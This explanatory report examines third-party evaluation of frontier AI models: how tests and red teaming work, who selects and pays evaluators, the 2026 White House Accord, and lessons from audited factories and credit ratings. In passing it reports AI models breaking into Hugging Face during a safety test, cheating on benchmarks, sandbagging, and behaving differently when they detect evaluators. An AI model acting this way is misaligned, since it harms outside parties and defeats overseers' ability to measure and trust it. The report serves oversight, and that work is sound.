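# Third-party AI evaluators: who chooses them, who oversees them, and whether they should have power to halt testing

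## What do third-party AI evaluators do?

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organisations that test the most capable AI models and the safety practices of the firms that build them. These firms, called frontier developers, are the handful of companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Evaluators include government institutes, nonprofits and businesses. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent verification, put their number at a few dozen worldwide.

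Evaluators supply evidence for decisions that developers still make. If evaluators find that a model is good at hacking, its developer may train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public. If they find that it lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They might test whether it can find and exploit a software flaw, whether it deceives its user, or whether a determined person can talk it out of a refusal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers run on many models to compare them.

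In red teaming, skilled people probe the model by hand, without a fixed set of tasks, and change their approach as they learn what works. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from January 2025, described it as slower and more expensive than benchmarking, but still able to detect improvements when models were reaching top marks on the benchmarks.

An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence. AI auditors mostly lack an equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors use, since no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Politicians and journalists often use "auditor" and "evaluator" interchangeably, and it is safer to assume they mean an evaluator.

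The term "third-party" comes from product certification. A maker that tests its own product does a first-party assessment. A customer who tests it before buying, or hires someone to do so, does a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no stake as a user. For example, OpenAI's own safety tests are first-party, and a bank's trial of an OpenAI model is second-party. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California) does third-party work when it tests the same model and publishes its findings.

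The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, says outside assessors can serve three functions. They can confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the same safety claims with their own methods, which the Forum calls robustness. Or they can supplement the developer's staff with additional labor and specialist knowledge. Supplementation is useful, but the Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims, and it is hard to tell apart from first-party testing by contractors.

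### Where outsiders enter a model's life

A frontier model begins as a long training run. Engineers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and test it to see how training is going. Long before release, employees may start using a promising checkpoint in their own work, to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. Eventually the developer settles on a final checkpoint, tests it, adds safeguards, tests it again, and releases the model with a "system card", a report that summarises the test results.

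Until recently, third-party evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Some testers quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said their time with a model had shrunk from weeks to days.

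The evaluator Apollo objects that this schedule misses some of the worst risks. A model with aims its developer never intended could do harm while employees are using it internally, months before any release. The risk also depends heavily on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by querying a finished model. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period with access to its systems and staff, so its argument is partly a pitch for its own services. The argument is still good, because a test that starts two weeks before release cannot prevent harm that happened two months earlier.

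Some evaluations start earlier. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence on how well each company could control its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision).

### One evaluation, step by step

Evaluations differ a good deal, but most go through roughly the same stages.

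The developer and the evaluator first agree on which model and which risk to assess, and whether to test the model's abilities or the safeguards around it. Time limits this scope more than anything else. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess the Astra model before its public release. It narrowed the assessment to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

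The evaluator and the AI company then agree on a contract, which covers confidentiality, equipment and the right to publish. The terms can be strict. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review that ran from July 21 to August 11, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from what they published.

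The evaluator then gets access to the model. Black-box access lets it only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access extends to the model's internals. Many arrangements fall in between, such as letting the evaluator read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Even black-box access may be limited. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection and soon hit its usage cap. Access also makes the evaluator a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

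Designing a test is hard because its tasks have to stand in for a real danger that nobody wants to bring about. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biological weapons. Questions on general microbiology may show only that the model has learned textbook material, so a better test concentrates on the steps that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as difficult laboratory protocols. Realistic tests can also be expensive. One company asked to build a harder hacking benchmark concluded that it would have to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

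Evaluators largely automate the test runs. They place the model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world, and give it tools to attempt each task. They preferably run each task many times, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently and small changes in wording or settings can shift the score.

Evaluators also have to work out what the scores show about the model. A model may pass a test because it has the skill or because it found a way to cheat the scoring, and it may fail because it lacks the skill, refused the task or was given a broken test. To tell these apart, evaluators have to read the records of individual runs, which is slow and hard to fit into four days.

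The developer usually reviews the findings before publication. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the public version. In the more restrictive OpenAI pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Some evaluators publish in full on their own websites, while others have their findings reported only in a passage of the developer's system card, often with little detail on how they reached them.

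### Who the evaluators are

The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first government institutes for this work. By 2025, ten nations had joined a network of such institutes, according to Scale AI's company announcement *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The first two institutes have since changed their names. Small specialist groups, most of them nonprofits, and a growing number of companies also do this work.

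| Evaluator | Type | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government | Runs voluntary tests with developers and works on measurement standards |
| METR | Specialist group | Measures what AI agents can do alone, and whether developers could lose control of them |
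| Apollo Research | Specialist group | Looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend |
| Transluce | Specialist group | Studies how models behave and builds tools for doing so |
| SecureBio | Specialist group | Tests models' abilities in biology |
| Irregular | Company | Tests hacking ability and security |
| Vals AI | Company | Tests models on professional tasks in law, finance and software |
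| Goodfire | Company | Studies models' internal workings |
| Accenture | Company | Supplies embedded evaluators to Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty |

METR is the best known of the specialist groups. Beth Barnes founded it alone in 2022, after leaving OpenAI, and it had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in 2024. Business Insider counted 35 in August 2026, as relayed by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). By October it had fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC also reports that METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because commitments may be paid over several years. METR is funded by donations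 and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access that they provide.

Barnes says that METR can raise the money it needs but is constrained by a lack of people. It has advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggles to hire. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, says the EU's AI Office also lacks the capacity to enforce safety standards, though it has a mandate to do so.

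Vals AI, by contrast, charges developers to test their models. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to students paying to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Inc. Russia reports that the company keeps its test questions secret so that developers cannot train on the answers. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Both organisations are far smaller than the developers they assess, which employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

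### What a clean result leaves open

A model that fails every task in a test of hacking ability may still be able to complete those tasks, because the evaluators have only seen it fail with the particular prompts and tools they used.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failing one doesn't set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of the model. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of memory flaw in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

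If a model fails 100 independent attempts at one kind of task, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate under those conditions is below about 3%, the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts at a 3% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested, so it does not cover better prompts, better tools or further training.

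Lower bounds on a model's capabilities are also less reliable than Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. A model may score well because its developer trained it on the benchmark or because it cheated. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well because it has recognised a test. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to. The team kept the tasks the same and varied only the identity it presented. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person claimed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes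 the change in behaviour harder to detect. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

How much this matters depends on the danger being tested for. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, evaluators need only be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities. That is difficult but possible in principle, especially if the developer gives them a version without safety training. To judge what the model might do on its own, they must be better than the model at drawing out its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart, writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been among the most pessimistic organisations on AI risk, conclude that evaluators cannot manage that if they judge models only by observed behaviour. One example of poor testing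 doesn't prove such a general claim, but nobody has yet shown a reliable way around the problem.

For some years, AI models were too weak to do much harm, and developers could make a passable case for releasing them by pointing to low test scores. As models improve, developers instead argue that a model could do damage but that safeguards and monitoring would stop it. To test this claim, evaluators have to examine the company as well as the model.

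### Why the questions became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The test had harmed an outside party, so it mattered who could halt such tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of that month, six large technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

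The pledges are voluntary, and NPR found no law requiring third-party evaluation. The pledges also left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, described a race to decide which organisations would get the role, while some White House officials and AI executives regarded the existing groups as too close to the companies. A White House official told her that companies worried about their models "have every right, reason and ability to throttle" them, which leaves developers to decide whether to stop.

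## Who chooses the evaluators today?

In most cases, the developer chooses the evaluators. Because no law requires third-party evaluation, an outsider who wants to examine an unreleased model needs the developer's consent, and the developer can attach conditions. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. The developer has the larger say over who evaluates the model, what they examine, when they start and whether they return.

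Once a model is released, anyone with an account can test it and publish the results, but these tests come too late to catch problems during internal deployment.

### Who gets invited

Six days after Amodei promised to bring in independent evaluators, Anthropic announced it had picked the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic cited Accenture's experience helping businesses and governments deploy AI, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*.

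Anthropic is also talking to METR, which would take part using its own funds but would still need an invitation. A developer can therefore choose an evaluator without paying it, although people often treat payment and selection as one problem. Anthropic says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that alone would not settle who chooses the evaluators. The Accenture deal is non-exclusive, and Anthropic expects to announce more partners, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

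The US government's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also needs developers' consent, because it works through voluntary agreements with them, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August 1 and arranged to brief selected companies on it. If the White House kept the text private, the companies it had not briefed would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, according to Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework*. A developer can decline to take part in this scheme, but it cannot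 choose a friendlier tester because the government is the only one available.

Developers also influence who is able to do the work. In an opinion article, Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, and that many researchers outside it depend on corporate partnerships for computing power. She argues that this dependence shapes which questions they ask. It also affects who gets chosen, since a research group that cannot afford to run large tests is unlikely to be considered as an evaluator.

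### What they examine

Outsiders cannot ask to test a model they have never heard of, so developers decide which models to offer for testing and then negotiate with the evaluator over which risks to study. When time is short, the schedule can determine which risks are studied, as it did in SecureBio's assessment of Astra.

Accenture's remit at Anthropic looks broad. It includes red teaming, tests of safeguards, and assessments of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. But Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation is new and has no set standards for scope, access, or how evaluators should report concerns. Until such standards exist, each contract has to define these terms.

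Desai (2026) explains in *Schellman CEO* how an evaluation with a narrow scope can mislead. A developer and the firm it hires to evaluate its safety controls can agree to leave out some major risks. The firm's favourable report may then be accurate, but customers may still read it as an endorsement of the whole system. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably gain business from the stricter rules she recommends. The problem she describes is still real.

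*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A developer could still choose a low level, but readers would know from the label how thorough the checking was.

### When they start, and who can end the work

The developer has the model and sets the release date, so it determines how long outsiders have to evaluate the model before release. The June executive order does little to change this. According to Michigan Public, companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release, so a company that submitted its model only five days before would be within those terms.

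Embedding evaluators within AI companies would make more of a difference, because they would not have to wait for a finished model. Amodei proposes "ongoing, employee-like access", and Anthropic says Accenture's evaluators will observe models during training and follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them.

Either side can end a voluntary arrangement. The $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each mention is an expected investment, which is weaker than a promise to keep the same evaluators for five years. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can exclude that evaluator from testing the next model, and no law requires it to give a reason. This is an inference from the lack of any duty to continue, not from a documented case of a developer dropping an evaluator over bad findings. Doing so might also bring the developer bad publicity. Still, evaluators who want access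 to the next model have some reason to be tactful when they report on the current one.

Evaluators can also quit, but they then lose their insight into the company, which can keep developing the model. Threatening to quit therefore gives them little leverage unless customers or officials care.

### What the White House Accord changed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. The accord is two pages long, including a page of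 signatures.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

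In the third layer, each company promises to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments" of whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, printed the clauses at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The last few words of that clause limit it a good deal. The company designs the controls, so the standard is what the company intended. Suppose a developer sets up a monitor that reads one in every thousand of its agents' actions. An auditor could confirm that the monitor does this, and the developer would have kept its promise. The clause does not require anyone to ask whether one in a thousand is enough to catch a dangerous agent, though a good auditor might ask anyway, if the contract allows.

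The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also gives the companies discretion over whom they choose. An accounting firm that checks records and a research group that tries to break the safeguards would both seem to qualify, though they would learn very different things. Desai notes that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

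The companies choose their evaluators by default. The Accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories instead agreed to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices among themselves. The auditor reports to the board committee, which is better than reporting to the managers who built the controls, but the four layers include no promise to publish the auditor's findings.

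The Accord also has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The text leaves open turning the four layers into law later. A company that ignored the auditor clause would face embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure might matter to firms that depend on the government's goodwill, but it is a poor substitute for a rule because it depends on who is president and what he objects to.

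The administration's AI task force started work in October and told labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On December 3, task force members met representatives of all six companies and agreed on dates. The White House said each company would set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor" by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to an agreement it still called nonbinding.

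These deadlines matter most for Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, because Anthropic and OpenAI had announced plans for outside evaluators before they signed. But METR had already tested internal models at Google and Meta, and Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step". *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, cites Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, among the executives calling for embedded evaluators. In December all four companies accepted a date for hiring an auditor, and the word "hire" strongly suggests that the companies choose their auditors.

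Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. An auditor hired early could help write the standards, but it would then be reviewing its own work, which Desai gives as a reason to doubt an assessor's objectivity.

### The dispute over who is acceptable

While the companies were deciding whom to invite, people in Washington and Silicon Valley argued over which evaluators deserved the job. The officials and executives who considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading labs had two complaints that were somewhat inconsistent with each other.

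One concern is evaluators' personal ties to AI companies. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, given its links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it.

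The other complaint is that several evaluators, including individuals at METR, have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members took up the risk of an AI catastrophe early, and some went on to work in AI safety.

An evaluator with friends at a company might go easy on it, while one who belongs to a movement worried about catastrophe might be too quick to find danger. The same person could have both biases, but they call for different remedies. An evaluator married to someone at the company could be recused from evaluating it. Recusal is much harder to apply to opinions, and a rule that excluded everyone who worries about AI risk would exclude a large share of the people who have studied it.

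METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended. The timing is a good answer for that investigation, but it does not cover any future work METR does at OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judging what models can do. That is probably true, but a close-knit community would be expected to think so, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

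#### Consultancies and contractors

Those who distrust the specialist groups can turn to firms that have long assessed technology for clients. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations miss important things, such as how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into the software it writes, or how much its answers vary between prompts. He said they "lean into that performance-only view of the world". This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks that companies use to advertise their models, but it applies less to groups such as METR, which also studies whether developers could lose control of their agents.

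Desai argues more broadly for the assurance profession, which has spent decades developing rules on competence, independence and quality review. She accepts that technical evaluators know more about how models behave and how attackers might use them, but says neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. She points to a new joint offering from AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' body. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

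Large firms have business ties to developers too. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, and more than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. At a minimum, they say, no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment should depend on the findings. A consultancy that helps clients deploy AI could find the condition on other business hard to meet, because the developers it inspects may also be its suppliers or partners. A small nonprofit funded by donors would meet it more easily, so the condition favors the small nonprofits in the Forum.

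#### Rivals as reviewers

Musk suggested that labs in the United States and China could review each other's models. The idea has some merit because rival developers employ people who understand frontier models, own enough computing power to test them properly, and have an incentive to find flaws, a combination no consultancy can offer.

But Curi reports that some people think peer review between labs is unlikely because the top companies compete so fiercely. A reviewer would need to see a competitor's unreleased model, and perhaps its safeguards, and no company would want to show these to the firm most able to copy them. The reviewer's motives would also be hard to judge. It might exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's launch, or overlook one in the hope of getting the same leniency when its own model is reviewed. Reviews between American and Chinese labs would also raise security concerns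 for both governments. Peer review could work better for published models or for agreed tests with narrow questions, where neither side has to reveal much, but outsiders need the least help in those cases.

A former Trump adviser called for a single trusted individual, the celebrated programmer John Carmack, to step in. Carmack might find things that others miss, but he could not test every frontier model alone, and somebody would still have to decide what he was allowed to see.

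#### One evaluator or several

The White House has shown little interest in choosing the evaluators itself. An official told Curi that the companies needed to reach a consensus on what they wanted "because they haven't agreed on anything". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but said that a handful of entities should not control oversight. The AI Evaluator Forum likewise wants each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

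Using several evaluators seems a better response to the dispute than searching for one nobody objects to. If METR and Accenture examined the same safeguards and reached the same conclusion, a reader who distrusted one of them would have less reason to dismiss that conclusion. The benefit depends on each evaluator having enough access to reach its own view, and it shrinks if the developer invites only evaluators it expects to agree. Under the Forum's conditions as worded, the companies would still invite the evaluators.

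### Objections to leaving it voluntary

Some critics doubt that any choice of evaluator can make up for evaluation being voluntary. Henry Papadatos, director of the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' openness about incidents was good but "only based on their goodwill". *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Months earlier, Hatheway had objected to an administration plan for a working group of officials and industry executives, arguing that a review designed with the companies under review is not independent.

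Developers can reasonably reply that somebody had to start. Anthropic said it was funding Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work". If it had waited for Congress or the White House to appoint an evaluator, it might have waited years while its models kept improving. An evaluator chosen by the developer can still find real faults, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. This is a good argument for starting with voluntary arrangements, but a weaker one for keeping them once there has been enough time to write rules.

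Making evaluation compulsory would not be enough by itself, however. Two weeks before the Accord, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required employers to have their AI hiring tools audited, but the scope appears to have been too narrow to change their behaviour much. The same could happen if Congress turned the Accord's auditor clause into law word for word, because each company would have to hire an auditor but could still decide how much to let that auditor examine.

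## What happens when an inspected company picks and pays its inspector?

Like AI developers, companies in other industries choose their own inspectors. Public companies hire the accountants who audit them, bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings, and factories in several countries hire the firms that check their pollution. An inspector who wants more work from a client has a reason to report what the client wants to hear.

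The best evidence on how much it matters who picks and pays the inspector comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Researchers changed this arrangement for about half of them, chosen at random, and sent other engineers to measure the pollution again.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity.

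The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At the price factories paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

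The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They moved 233 to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit.
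- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

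The readings for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) show what the auditors had been doing. The table gives the share that fell just under the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors who invent readings have reason to put them just under the limit, so that the factory appears legal but not suspiciously clean. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while backchecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, old-system auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

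Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms signing up. This suggests that the terms of the work may matter at least as much as who does it, which is relevant to the argument in Washington over which AI evaluators people can trust.

The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives this as a 28% cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system also affect the average, and the estimated fall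 is only about half as large when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

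#### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced all parts of the new system together because they had too few factories to test each part alone. Nobody can tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from taking away the factory's choice of auditor, and how much came from the central pool, the higher fee or the backchecks.

There is weaker evidence, from non-randomised comparisons, on two of the parts. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that new-system auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Auditors also reported more accurately when they had recently had a surprise backcheck at an old-system factory.

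Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool pays a flat fee but factories still choose their auditors, they can pick lenient ones. If a regulator assigns auditors at random but the fee is too low, the auditors will skip the measurements. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. This is economic reasoning, not a measured result, but I see little in the data against it, and it means the experiment is weak support for a pooled fund without the other parts.

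Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence who inspects a given factory. Industry still pays for the audits at a fixed price.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings during the four-year gap because both rated many of the same bonds.

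*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

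That looks like bias, but better information is a serious rival explanation. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. A company may tell more to an agency it has hired, and the agency may then have good reasons for a higher rating. The agencies might have been both learning more and flattering their clients somewhat. AI evaluators also need the developer's cooperation, so this is an argument against treating every commercial tie as purely harmful.

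The evidence of bias is stronger for securities built from bundles of mortgages and other loans. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after accounting for a large set of credit risks. The bias was largest for very complex deals, presumably because outsiders find it harder to tell a generous rating from a correct one when a deal is complex. Frontier AI is at least as hard for outsiders to judge.

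The three largest credit rating agencies' yearly revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, with most of the increase coming from complex products, according to a 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* records that the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Many other things went wrong in those years, so the crisis doesn't show how much damage the payment arrangement did.

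#### Shopping among honest raters

A client can get an inflated rating even if every rater is honest. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes this as rating shopping, in which a firm approaches several agencies and does business with the one that offers the best rating. Honest agencies sometimes rate too high and sometimes too low, and the firm picks one that erred in its favor.

Choosing the most favourable of several ratings can introduce a large bias. If three raters make independent errors that follow a bell curve and average zero, the most favourable rating will be too favourable by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. An AI developer could exploit this by privately trying out three evaluators and publicising only the one with the mildest findings. Paying all three from a common fund would not prevent this. Requiring the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissions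 would help more.

### Enron and the 737 MAX

The best-known failure of a company-paid auditor is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron's collapse in 2001. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

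The Enron scandal weakens a common defence of the arrangement, that auditors will protect their reputations, though one scandal cannot show how often auditors give in to pressure from clients. Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and did not survive the scandal. Fear of that outcome was not enough to make it stand up to Enron, perhaps because the people handling the account had more to lose from offending the client than from a disaster that might never come.

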